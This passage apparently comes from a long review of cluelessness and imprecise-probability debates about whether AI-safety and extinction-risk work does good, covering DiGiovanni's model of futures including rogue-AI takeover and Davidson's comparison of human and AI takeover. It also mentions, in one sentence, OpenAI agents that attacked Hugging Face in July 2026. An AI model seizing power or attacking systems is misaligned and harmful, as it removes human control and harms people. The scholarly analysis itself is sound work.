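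Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing small safety improvements until they can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it instead. This advice might apply to fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers had held back from using, partly because they feared killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A small safety improvement might persuade them to use the weapons while the danger was still considerable. But nobody knows where the thresholds are for real weapons, and a researcher who wrongly kept a finding secret would leave states using a more dangerous technology than necessary.

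### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Safety research can speed up AI development partly because a system that does what its developer intends is a better product. Such a system can earn more money to fund a more capable successor, or help researchers build one.

Safety researchers can also discover things that help others build more capable models. Guest and colleagues mention a 2023 project that let models handle longer texts. Its developers said it "would not have been possible" without ideas from research into how models work internally. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental contributions matter much overall, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. That seems reasonable for most findings, but a few important ones could account for most of safety research's effect on capabilities.

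A project's effect on risk depends on how much it advances safety compared with capability. Suppose researchers need ten more years to make superintelligence safe, and companies will build it in eight. A project that saves two years of safety work but brings superintelligence one year closer shrinks the gap from two years to one. If it instead saved one year and brought superintelligence two years closer, the gap would grow to three. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) likewise warns that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire, and advises researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

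### Keeping the benefit of a safety gain

Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to favour research that reduces large-scale risks without making AI much more useful, since companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. Promising examples include detecting unusual behaviour, stopping models from seeking unnecessary power, and deliberately creating small examples of dangerous behaviour to study. Applicants for funding would have to explain how their project reduces risk, and outside experts would look for flaws in the explanation.

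They also suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards. This would make it harder for other scientists to check the findings or build on them, so Guest and colleagues think it will often be a bad idea.

To guard against false security, they recommend outside auditors and clear statements about whether a method will still work on more capable systems. They also want companies to keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a system after release. A company can do this if customers use the system through its servers, but not if it lets them download a copy.

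Their main remedy for the dangerous valley is licensing, which would let a regulator block a release that is good for the company but bad for everyone else. A regulator could also limit how widely a company uses a system. If the company in the earlier example could make at most 15 deployments, at a 1% risk each, the total risk would be 14%, lower than before the safety improvement. This kind of limit would keep much of the benefit even if nobody could predict how eager the company would be to expand.

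A partial improvement might also lead regulators to mistakenly approve a system they would otherwise have blocked. Guest and colleagues are nevertheless confident that governments and charities can manage these problems well enough to make their support for alignment research very beneficial, though they don't estimate how large the problems are. Companies could help by recording, before each major safety improvement, which systems they plan to release and how widely. Researchers could then compare those plans with what the companies did afterwards.

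## Working out the sign with ranges instead of single numbers

Each way an intervention can backfire adds a quantity to estimate, such as how many attackers a warning attracts or how far a careful lab falls behind. Nobody has good figures for most of these. A donor can pick a single number for each anyway, or calculate with ranges and check whether the intervention's estimated effect has the same sign throughout.

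### Expected values that come as a set

An imprecise expected value is a set of expected values, one for each probability distribution the evidence allows. Suppose someone values a takeover by misaligned ASI at 0 if the ASI keeps everything and at 10 if it leaves humans a small share of the universe. If the evidence allows any chance between 10% and 60% that it would leave them a share, the takeover's expected value ranges from 1 to 6. As DiGiovanni points out, knowing exactly how likely a takeover is wouldn't narrow this range.

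In symbols, each allowed distribution P gives option A the expected value

EV_P(A) = Σ P(w | A) · V(w)

and the imprecise expected value of A is the set of all these results. It differs from a margin of error. A pollster who reports 52%, plus or minus 3, thinks the true figure is more likely to be near 52% than near 55%. Someone with an imprecise expected value has no such view about the numbers in the set, and so has no basis for settling on the midpoint.

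Maximality is the rule that one option is better than another only if every allowed distribution gives it the higher expected value. If some distributions favour the first option and others the second, the two are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. An intervention has a positive sign, on this rule, only if it beats doing nothing under every distribution. Here are three invented projects:

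| Distribution | Project A | Project B | Project C | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | −4 | −6 | +1 | 0 |
| Middle | +3 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Optimistic | +12 | +10 | +1 | 0 |

A is better than B because it does better in every row, even though their ranges overlap almost completely. So two options with overlapping ranges are incomparable only if some distribution reverses their order. Neither A nor B has a definite sign, since both are worse than doing nothing in the pessimistic row. C has a positive sign, but it isn't better than A, which does better in two of the three rows.

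DiGiovanni adds that a project can lose its positive sign by displacing another project whose own sign is unknown. Suppose C persuades a donor who would have funded A to drop it. C's value then includes whatever the world gains or loses by not having A, so it becomes +5, −2 or −11. Projects to reduce existential risk often compete for the same donors and staff, so this could be common.

### Four lasting futures

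DiGiovanni applies this method to a programme of AI safety research. In the model, civilisation may soon settle permanently into one of four states, and the programme matters only by changing how likely each one is. In the first three, whoever is in charge makes their values permanent and starts to colonise space. The fourth covers all other futures, including those where civilisation is destroyed and intelligent life evolves again.

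| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI that has taken power from humans | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | Whatever makes the four changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Everything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The units of value are arbitrary. The net value of the programme is:

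Σ (change in probability of each future) × (value of that future)

The changes sum to zero because any probability one future loses goes to the others. Their ranges include both positive and negative numbers because the programme might backfire.

DiGiovanni then works out three pairs of cases:

| Case | Change: rogue AI | Change: benevolent | Change: malevolent | Change: other | Value: rogue AI | Value: benevolent | Value: malevolent | Value: other | Net value |
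|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.020 | +0.0100 | +0.0010 | +0.0090 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.0058 |
| 2 | −0.020 | +0.0100 | +0.0010 | +0.0090 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.0122 |
| 3 | −0.005 | +0.0100 | +0.0050 | −0.0100 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 4 | +0.005 | +0.0100 | +0.0050 | −0.0200 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 5 | −0.002 | +0.0020 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.0010 |
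| 6 | −0.002 | +0.0004 | 0.0000 | +0.0016 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.0003 |

In case 1, the programme cuts the chance of rogue AI by two percentage points, and the sum is:

(−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

Case 2 lowers the value of benevolent human rule from 2.0 to 0.2, which changes the result to −0.0122. This is a failure of outcome robustness because the programme lowers the chance of an AI takeover, as its funders wanted, but makes the total outcome worse.

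In this model, the programme does good only if benevolent human rule is worth more than 1.42, about twice the 0.7 assigned to rogue AI. DiGiovanni presents this pair as a question about whether benevolent humans would be better or worse than rogue AI, but being slightly better isn't enough here, because almost half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to the catch-all, which is worth 0.

Cases 3 and 4 differ in whether the programme lowers or raises the chance of an AI takeover. Implementation robustness fails because the programme may raise the risk it is meant to lower. Rogue AI is worth 0 in both cases, so the harm comes from losing the outcomes it replaces. The probability of rogue AI is one percentage point higher in case 4, and that point is taken from the catch-all, which is worth 0.5 in this pair, so the result falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

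In the last pair, the programme cuts the chance of rogue AI by the same small amount in both cases, but implementation robustness fails through a side effect. In case 5, all of the freed probability goes to benevolent humans. In case 6, only a fifth does, and the rest goes to other futures, which are assumed in this pair to be worse than rogue AI. The result falls from +0.0010 to −0.0003. With these values, at least 37.5% of the freed probability must go to benevolent humans for the programme to do good.

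If all six cases belong in the set, the programme and doing nothing are incomparable.

### What humanity's survival is worth

The usual case for preventing extinction is based on the number of people who could live in the future and the assumption that their lives will be good on average. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) objects that nobody can say whether lives will still be good on average in a million years, and that the count leaves out all nonhuman beings.

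Even the present is hard to evaluate once animals are counted. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, so the total value of the world today depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering matters. If humanity survives, it might abolish factory farming or take it to other planets. Extinction would end factory farming but would also leave nobody to help wild animals.

Digital minds could matter even more because there might be so many of them. Suppose a future has a thousand digital minds for every human. If each human life is worth +10 and each digital life +0.1, the total is +110 per human. If each digital life is worth −0.1 instead, the total is −90, so a small difference in how well digital minds live can determine whether the future is good or bad overall.

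Past trends support a decent case for optimism. People live much longer than they used to and lose far fewer children to disease, and the philosopher Peter Singer argues that they have gradually extended their moral concern from their own tribe to all of humanity. *Axiological Cluelessness* accepts these trends for the sake of argument but doubts that anyone can project them over millions of years, when even population and climate projections usually stop within 130 years. It also uses Karl Popper's argument that history depends on discoveries, which nobody can predict in detail without having already made them.

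Popper's argument shows that we can't predict what future people will know, but we might still be able to predict something about what they will want. If most people keep trying to improve their own lives and few want misery for its own sake, that would favour good futures over bad ones. These motives would do much less to protect animals and digital minds, which might have no say in how they are treated.

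In its strongest version, *Axiological Cluelessness* gives good and bad futures equal probability, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction is then worth roughly as much as saving the people who would have died in the catastrophe. If $1 billion cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, it would save about 80,000 of today's 8 billion people in expectation, at a cost of $12,500 each, which is more than the best charities spend to save a life.

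But zero is a very precise estimate for someone who claims to know nothing about the future. Suppose the future's value could be anything from 10¹³ good lives to the same number of equally bad ones. The same cut in risk would then be worth anywhere from +100 million to −100 million lives, and the 80,000 lives would barely change either figure. Someone who values the future at zero should give to a health charity, while someone who uses the range can't say whether the health charity is better or worse than cutting the risk.

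People who think the future will probably be good face a further problem. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that efforts to bring about a long happy future also make a long miserable one more likely, because they may succeed only in making the future long. In his model, when a donation reduces the probability of early extinction, half of that probability goes to a long happy future, a third to a mediocre one and a sixth to a long miserable one.

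Suppose the happy future is worth 100, the mediocre one 10, the miserable one −100 and early extinction 0. Their initial chances are 10%, 30%, 10% and 50%, respectively. A large donation then cuts the chance of extinction by 0.6 percentage points, which raises the expected value from 3 to 3.22. On this measure, the donation would do good unless the miserable future were worse than −320.

Pettigrew thinks expected value is the wrong measure, because it ignores people's aversion to risk. A risk-averse rule gives extra weight to bad outcomes. One simple version starts with the worst future and adds each step up from it, multiplied by the *square* of the probability of doing at least that well:

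Before: −100 + (0.9² × 100) + (0.4² × 10) + (0.1² × 90) = −16.50

After: −100 + (0.899² × 100) + (0.405² × 10) + (0.103² × 90) = −16.58

The donation now makes things worse. The same reasoning would favour causing extinction. Pettigrew expects many people to find this conclusion troubling, and he examines how they might resist it.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that risk aversion strengthens the case for the projects it favors, which Greaves and MacAskill regard as ways to prevent catastrophes. The disagreement comes from different views of the worst case. A cautious person who thinks the worst case is extinction tries to prevent it, while one who thinks it is a billion years of misery worries about anything that makes such a long future possible.

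Greaves and MacAskill also argue that AI safety is worthwhile even if humanity's survival is bad overall. They expect a long-lasting civilisation whether or not AI takes over, so safety work would aim to improve that civilisation rather than ensure it exists. Their argument therefore depends on whether humans would run the future better than AIs, rather than on whether survival is good.

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI that seizes power with a person or small group that uses AI to do it. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AIs for being kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. Someone who would take over the world is also more likely than most people to be vengeful or sadistic.

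However, an AI that seizes power isn't a typical AI either. Suppose we scored everyone's values, with higher scores being better, and humans averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, even though AIs have better values on average. Davidson accepts that this is a reason to worry more about AI, but he doesn't think it is decisive, because whether an agent seizes power may depend more on its respect for law and cooperation than on how good its goals are.

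A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had previously concluded that a human takeover would probably be better. Davidson himself warned that developers would increasingly reward AIs for finishing tasks, which might make the AIs less kind. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 make that warning look more serious.

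Davidson's argument is mostly about the people DiGiovanni calls malevolent. It supports valuing their rule below that of rogue AI, as DiGiovanni's ranges nearly always do. A safety programme that prevented an AI takeover but led to malevolent people ruling instead would therefore do harm in most versions of the model. But Davidson's argument gives little support to case 2, in which AIs that took power from humans do much better than well-meaning humans would have.

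DiGiovanni allows that possibility because benevolent humans might think less carefully than AIs before making their values permanent, or might be worse at cooperating. This isn't absurd, since kind rulers who were wrong about which beings can suffer could do enormous harm without noticing.

The sign also depends on who would settle the galaxies if humans didn't. If aliens would, humanity's survival replaces their civilisation with ours, and we would have to know whether they are kinder than we are, which nobody has any evidence about. This is why the catch-all in DiGiovanni's model can have a higher value than rogue AI or a negative one.

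### Are the ranges too wide?

DiGiovanni says the numbers in the model come "out of thin air" and that this is the point, since nobody has good reasons for narrower ranges. That is a fair answer to someone who wants a single number, but the ends of a range need a defence too, because under maximality a single unfavourable distribution is enough to make a project's sign indeterminate.

The result also depends on whether the values vary together. As a simplification, DiGiovanni lets the value of each future vary independently of the others, so a low value for benevolent humans can be combined with a high value for rogue AI. But much of our uncertainty applies to several futures at once. If large civilisations tend to contain a lot of suffering whoever runs them, that lowers both values. Anything that lowers all four values by the same amount has no effect on the result, because the changes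 in probability sum to zero.

If the values vary independently, benevolent human rule can be anything from 0.8 worse than rogue AI to 2 better. If they rise and fall together, from 0 and 0.2 at the bottom of their ranges to 1 and 2 at the top, benevolent humans are always better, by between 0.2 and 1. The next table keeps the changes in probability from the six cases but moves all four values together in this way:

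| Changes in probability from | All values at the bottom | All values in the middle | All values at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases 1 and 2 | −0.0003 | +0.0067 | +0.0136 |
| Case 3 | +0.0015 | +0.0010 | +0.0005 |
| Case 4 | +0.0035 | −0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Case 5 | +0.0004 | +0.0012 | +0.0020 |
| Case 6 | −0.0002 | +0.0005 | +0.0012 |

The failure of outcome robustness in the first pair almost disappears, since the programme does good everywhere except in the lowest 2% of the ranges. Case 6 also improves a lot. But in case 4 the programme still does harm over more than half of the range, because better information about values can't make a programme beneficial if it causes the takeover it was meant to prevent.

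Assuming that the values always move together is as artificial as assuming that they never do. Some of DiGiovanni's doubts are about the difference between humans and AIs, such as which would think harder before making permanent choices, and these doubts don't cancel. Whether case 2 belongs in the set depends on how large these doubts are, which we can't determine from the width of the two ranges.

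The changes in probability can't vary freely either. If they did, the highest net value in the model would be +0.092, about sixteen times the result in case 1. It would come from a safety programme that raised the chance of rogue AI by one percentage point and cut the chance of malevolent human rule by 4.6 points. None of the six cases resembles this, but the ranges alone don't rule it out.

In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in July 2026, someone asked DiGiovanni which distributions belong in the set. The set could include every distribution that the evidence doesn't exclude, or only those we have a positive reason to take seriously. DiGiovanni answered, roughly, that we should try to choose probabilities as someone with precise beliefs would, and include all the candidates whenever the choice among them seems arbitrary.

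Some probabilities are still precise. Suppose an urn contains coins with one grey side and one black side, and every coin biased towards grey has a partner equally biased towards black. A coin drawn at random could have almost any bias, but DiGiovanni agrees that the chance it lands on grey is exactly one half. An intervention's unknown effects are different because we have reasons to think they aren't symmetrical, though we don't know which way they lean.

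The questioner also asked whether those reasons justify only a limited spread, no wider than the plausible effect of the biases behind them. If so, a large enough benefit can keep its sign. But it may be impossible to say exactly where a set ends. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, quote Jesse Clifton, a judge in an essay competition about this argument, who thinks the boundaries are "hopelessly fuzzy". In a borderline case, neither a funder who thinks the sign is positive nor a sceptic who thinks it is lost can show that they are right.

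Greaves and MacAskill are much more confident about where the limits are. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they say that no plausible degree of imprecision would undermine their argument for work on AI risk. Their example of an unreasonable view combines 10¹⁴ expected future people, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a $1 billion programme that removes only 0.001% of that chance:

10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives per $1 billion

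This is 0.001 lives per $100, less than bed nets save. They don't think any reasonable set contains a distribution this pessimistic, but they are more confident that such a distribution would be unreasonable as someone's only estimate.

They are probably right about this example, since few people who follow AI would now defend a 0.001% chance of catastrophe. But the programme still does a little good in the example, so it can't show whether spending the money could raise the risk. Suppose that on a single reasonable distribution, the $1 billion raises the risk by 0.001 percentage points, as much as Greaves and MacAskill expect it to lower it. With 10¹⁴ future people, the expected loss would be a billion lives, or 100 for every $100. To establish that the programme does good on balance, they would need to show that no reasonable distribution has it raising the risk on net by any amount, which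 a low estimate of the benefits doesn't show.

Evidence could narrow some of these ranges. Researchers can check whether companies that adopted a safety method released their next models sooner, or whether the people who joined a programme would otherwise have done more useful work. Such evidence would help more with cases 3 to 6 than with cases 1 and 2, which depend on how good the distant future would be.

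### From an extinction button to real advocacy

Jim Buhler's August 2026 story *The Train to Arbitraryland* starts with a choice whose sign is obvious and makes it more realistic one step at a time. The passengers are travelling towards a country where people's beliefs about how to do good impartially are no better justified than the opposite beliefs. They want to stay on as long as possible without crossing the border, but nobody knows where it is. Anyone unsure whether human extinction would be bad gets off before the train leaves, so the only remaining question is whether an act makes extinction less likely.

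| Stop | Main new source of doubt |
|---|---|
| 1. Don't press a button that is certain to cause extinction | None |
| 2. Stop a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity | The AI might fail, and humanity might be safer afterwards |
| 3. Stop the world's best bioengineers from releasing a pandemic meant to kill everyone | They are more likely to fail than the AI |
| 4. Stop the leaders of all nuclear states from trying to wipe out humanity | Survivors might rebuild |
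| 5. Stop the US president alone from trying to do so | Survival is more likely still |
| 6. Stop the US president from launching a first strike on Russia | The war would hit some countries much harder than others |
| 7. Persuade the US to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The effects now depend on diplomacy |
| 8. Persuade the US to spend more on preventing nuclear proliferation | This might distract from AI, or look like a threat to rivals |
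| 9. *Try* to persuade the US to take existential risk from nuclear weapons more seriously | The US might become more afraid of Russia and readier to retaliate |

The doubt that begins at the second stop resembles a problem in forestry, where putting out small fires can make later ones worse. Let *a* be the chance that an attack kills everyone and R the later risk of extinction if there is no attack. Let *d* be how much surviving the attack would reduce that later risk. Stopping the attack improves humanity's chances of survival if:

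a(1 − R) > (1 − a)d

Surviving can't remove more risk than there is, so *d* can't be larger than R. It follows that stopping the attack is always right if *a* is greater than R. If the later risk is 20%, for example:

| Chance that the attack kills everyone | How low the later risk would have to fall for the attack to help |
|---|---|
| 90% | Impossible |
| 30% | Impossible |
| 10% | Below 11.1% |
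| 1% | Below 19.2% |

The sign at the second stop is therefore secure if the AI is likely to succeed. A nuclear first strike is harder to judge, because if it had only a 1% chance of ending humanity, that risk could be outweighed if the strike made people even slightly more cautious in a lasting way. Schwitzgebel's story about a nuclear war relied on the same effect, but Chappell is probably right that survivors would cope badly, in which case *d* is negative and preventing the strike is even better. The sign at the sixth stop is less secure than at the second, but it still looks positive.

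Tony, the passenger who explains the route, always gets off well before the ninth stop, which is the first choice real people face. She has never reached the eighth either, and isn't sure about the seventh. Her doubts about these later stops are harder to answer because they don't depend on a catastrophe having good effects. A government that worries more about nuclear war might start arms talks or prepare to launch faster, and there are specific reasons to expect each.

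The sign therefore seems most likely to become indeterminate between the sixth stop and the eighth. Up to the sixth, somebody is about to attack and the person on the train can stop them. After that there is no attack to stop, and the result depends on how several governments react to one another. The move from persuading to *trying* to persuade matters less. If a failed attempt has no effect, the chance of failure makes the expected effect smaller without reversing it.

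One commenter objected that the button at the first stop is a clear case only because its description includes the outcome. If we knew only that a button was labeled "guaranteed catastrophe", we would have to ask whether the label was true. Buhler replied by pointing to the second stop, where nobody knows for certain that the AI will succeed but stopping it still seems justified. The commenter found this less convincing because it works only if we already have some idea of the long-term expected value.

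*The Train to Arbitraryland* distinguishes the view that nobody could justify a judgement about the overall good in any imaginable situation from the view that people today almost never can. DiGiovanni holds something like the second view, and has accepted that people with much more evidence and better models of the cosmos could compare some actions. In *AMA*, DiGiovanni added that this would be very hard, because a good enough theory would have to cover a "ludicrously complex" web of factors, though advanced AI might help.

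To defend the second view, DiGiovanni has to show that nearly every real choice lies past the border. The border can be vague and the view still true, just as heaps exist even though nobody knows exactly how many grains make one. But because the border is vague, someone has to examine the real choices closest to it before ruling them all out.

Buhler thinks the most promising way forward is to look for a real choice that comes before the border, but doesn't attempt the search. A good place to start might be between the sixth and seventh stops, with measures that make an accidental launch less likely and give rivals little reason to feel threatened, such as a more reliable hotline. Tony could still object that fewer false alarms would leave governments less frightened of nuclear weapons. For the hotline to lose its clear sign, that loss of fear would have to cause more danger than the hotline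 removes by preventing accidents.

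## How to choose when the sign is unknown

Someone who can't find a project with a clear sign still has to decide how to use their money and time. DiGiovanni thinks concern for everyone's welfare can't tell them what to do. In June 2026, DiGiovanni restated the case for this view in three premises and asked critics to attack it. The critics' answers include tossing a coin, preferring options by degrees, ignoring effects that nobody can assess, and gathering knowledge and money first.

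### The argument in three premises

The argument is about impartial preferences, which rest only on an action's total consequences for everyone, everywhere and at any time.

1. To justify an impartial preference for A over B, we must expect that A would have the higher expected value if we could add up all the possible consequences of both. It isn't enough that a rule of thumb favours A.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower or the same. Precise numbers and best guesses don't solve this, because we would be choosing them arbitrarily.
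3. Our understanding of any two actions' total consequences is that coarse, if only because of unawareness.

It follows that we are never justified in impartially preferring one action to another.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) illustrates the problem of arbitrary numbers with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 28% to 70%. A bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails has an expected value between −44 cents and +40 cents, so choosing a single probability in effect decides whether to take the bet.

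DiGiovanni accepts that there are impartial reasons for and against most projects, and denies only that anyone can tell which side is stronger. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude from this that nothing matters or that people should do nothing. If funding a project and doing nothing are incomparable, doing nothing isn't better than funding it. Other moral reasons also remain, such as honesty and compassion. A scientist might develop vaccines because she promised to, or because she feels for the people who would otherwise fall ill, but she couldn't say that her work makes the world as a whole better than the alternative would.

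Some philosophers, including Richard Chappell, argue that one of the premises must be false because some actions are obviously better for the world than others. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly perceive an action's total consequences, so a feeling that they are good needs support from beliefs about what those consequences are. This is a good reply in the case of a donation to an AI safety group, but it is less convincing in the case of a button that is certain to cause extinction.

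Another objection is that people who treat options as incomparable can lose money for nothing. Suppose a donor can't rank projects A and B and has a voucher for A plus $100. She might swap it for B, since neither is better, and then swap B for A without the $100. DiGiovanni replies that this assumes she must ignore what she gave up earlier. If she remembers the $100, she can refuse the second swap. This avoids the loss, but it makes her choice depend on her past as well as her current options.

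What a donor should do depends on which premise is wrong. If the first is wrong because it is acceptable to ignore effects we can't assess, the donor should probably prioritize helping people now. If the second is wrong and we should trust our best guesses, the donor has to weigh every consideration, however strange.

### Tossing a coin

Suppose the evidence allows two probability distributions, which give three projects these expected values:

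| Option | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Neither A nor B beats C under both distributions, so maximality doesn't rank either of them above C. But the coin toss does beat C under both.

Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. In Thornley's example, nobody has any idea whether some claim is true, so its probability could be below 1% or above 99%. One option saves 100 lives if the claim is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two options saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability, so we are justified in preferring it to saving one.

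This prize-winning essay relies on a general result: if an option doesn't come first under any allowed distribution, some random mixture of the other options beats it under all of them. The result requires the set of allowed distributions to include every weighted average of its members. If C were worth 6 under both distributions in the table, it would come first under neither, yet no mixture of A and B would beat it under both. If the average of the two distributions is added to the set, C comes first under that average, because A and B are worth 5 each.

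Thornley concludes that we should avoid options that never have the highest expected value, and choose one that has a higher expected value than every other option under at least one distribution. An easy way to find such an option is to write down the probabilities we would give if forced to, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Thornley notes that this is close to ordinary expected-value reasoning.

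It is harder to show that a real option never comes first. Thornley's example was giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. It seemed that no amount of reflection could show $5 to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that the three gifts might tie for first, and Thornley agreed that the test doesn't work. One would have to ask whether any reasonable distribution ranks the gift first, or joint first, among all the available options.

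Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, called the argument neat but thought that being best under one distribution is very weak support for an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton wouldn't let such weak support override other moral views, and wasn't sure that anyone could identify the best options in practice.

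Clifton also finds it odd to prefer a coin toss to C. Once the coin lands, the donor is left with A or B, and neither is better than C, so she no longer has an impartial reason to go through with the plan. Thornley grants that this is odd but thinks avoiding it means giving up another plausible assumption. Thornley's rule doesn't require anyone to toss coins, since it uses the mixtures only to rule options out.

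A donor could often give half her money to each project instead of flipping a coin. If the benefits are proportional to the money, this also yields 5 under both distributions, and if she makes both gifts at once, she cannot change her mind between them.

But splitting helps only if the two projects do harm under different distributions. Suppose A is worth +10 under one distribution and −8 under another, and B is the reverse. Half of each is worth +1 under both, which is better than doing nothing. If a third distribution gives both projects −8, the mixture is also worth −8 under it, and the sign is indeterminate again. For instance, a donor who fears that all AI safety research speeds up AI gains nothing by dividing her money between two AI safety projects. Doing nothing may also be the best option under some distribution, in which case Thornley's rule allows it.

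### Preferring an option by degrees

Choosing by coin toss keeps the maximality rule, but other critics object to the rule itself. Andreas Mogensen had already applied maximality to charitable giving in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), arguing that many of effective altruists' priorities are hard to reconcile with it.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that maximality doesn't favour an action if even one probability distribution makes it worse than the alternative. Suppose a group of beings faces a lifetime of torture. Doing nothing prevents none of it, while the expected effect of acting ranges, across the distributions, from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality doesn't favour acting here, because acting adds a nanosecond under one of the distributions.

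The rule also makes tiny changes decisive. *A note against the maximality rule* (2026) considers someone who puts the chance that an AI pause would lower existential risk between 45% and 65%. Suppose the possible harm and benefit of a pause are equally large. Maximality then favors neither option, even if the range starts at 49.9%. If it starts at 50.1%, maximality favors the pause without qualification. Vinding adds that the jump looks even more arbitrary when the ends of the range are vague.

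*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) discusses a related complaint that Lopes made in 1983. She argued that refusing to choose because two ranges of expected values overlap is no more defensible than refusing because two ranges of possible outcomes overlap. Maximality partly escapes this complaint, since one option can be better under every distribution even when the ranges of expected values overlap. But maximality still gives fewer verdicts as the set of distributions gets wider, and somebody has to decide how wide to make the set.

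Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. One option is fully better if it wins under every distribution. Otherwise, Vinding suggests this measure as a simple example:

(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

If A's expected value ranges from −2 to 10 and B's from 0 to 2, the ranges have midpoints of 4 and 1 and half-widths of 6 and 1. The score is (4 − 1) / (6 + 1) = 3/7, or about 0.43, which indicates a moderate preference for A.

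Vinding argues for using the midpoint because it minimizes the largest possible error and because any other point would build in optimism or pessimism. Vinding admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary but considers maximality's sudden jumps more arbitrary.

A more technical objection comes from Clifton. Adding the same background event to both options can reverse the preference, even though the event happens whichever one we choose. Vinding gives an example with four distributions:

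| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Background event | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A plus the event | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B plus the event | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

The score favours A by 0.5 without the event and B by 0.5 with it. Vinding thinks this could be reasonable if the range of total outcomes is what matters. But it seems a serious problem for a longtermist, because almost everything in the universe is background to a donation, and the verdict could depend on how much of that background the donor includes. Taking the midpoint of the differences between A and B would avoid this problem, but Clifton notes that such a rule can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

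The measure also depends on the ends of the ranges, which people know least about. The donor's project, worth between −12 and +24, scores +0.33 against doing nothing. If the pessimistic end were −30, it would score −0.11. DiGiovanni sees no reason to think that the good end of a real project's range is further from zero than the bad end. Vinding replies that the best-supported projects have stronger arguments for them than against them, and that comparing the best project with the worst would make the difference easier to see.

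Another commenter questioned whether a distribution can be an outlier. The commenter argued that if the set contains every reasonable way of interpreting the evidence, it gives no reason to put less weight on some members. Vinding replied that people who can separate plausible distributions from implausible ones can presumably also tell that some are more plausible than others.

Vinding's criticism of the veto is convincing where a range is clearly lopsided, as in the torture case. It is much less useful for a project whose possible harms and benefits are about equal. Suppose bed nets do 1 unit of good now and have long-run effects between −1,000 and +1,000. Their score is 0.001. If the top of the long-run range were 990 instead, the score would be about −0.004, so a 1% error at one end would reverse the verdict.

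### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Most people would choose bed nets over granting a wish without worrying about the year 10,000. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2025) try to turn this way of choosing into a theory. Bracketing means basing a choice on the effects we can compare and setting aside those we are clueless about. It challenges the first premise because it justifies a preference without an expectation about *total* consequences.

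Their main example, adapted from Mogensen, is a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation:

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Seriously ill child | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor grants a wish, and anywhere from 30% to 80% if she buys bed nets, because the nets might increase the population. The wish then has a total expected value of 6, and the nets have one between −60 and 15. Neither option is better across the whole range, so maximality permits both. If future people are left out, the nets are worth ten times as much as the wish.

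Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of bracketing. In bottom-up bracketing, we consider the people affected one by one, leave out anyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, we find the groups whose combined welfare we can compare between the options, but which we can't enlarge without becoming clueless. We then favour an option if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one.

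The two versions agree about the bed nets but not about the next case, in which nobody has any idea how likely some event is:

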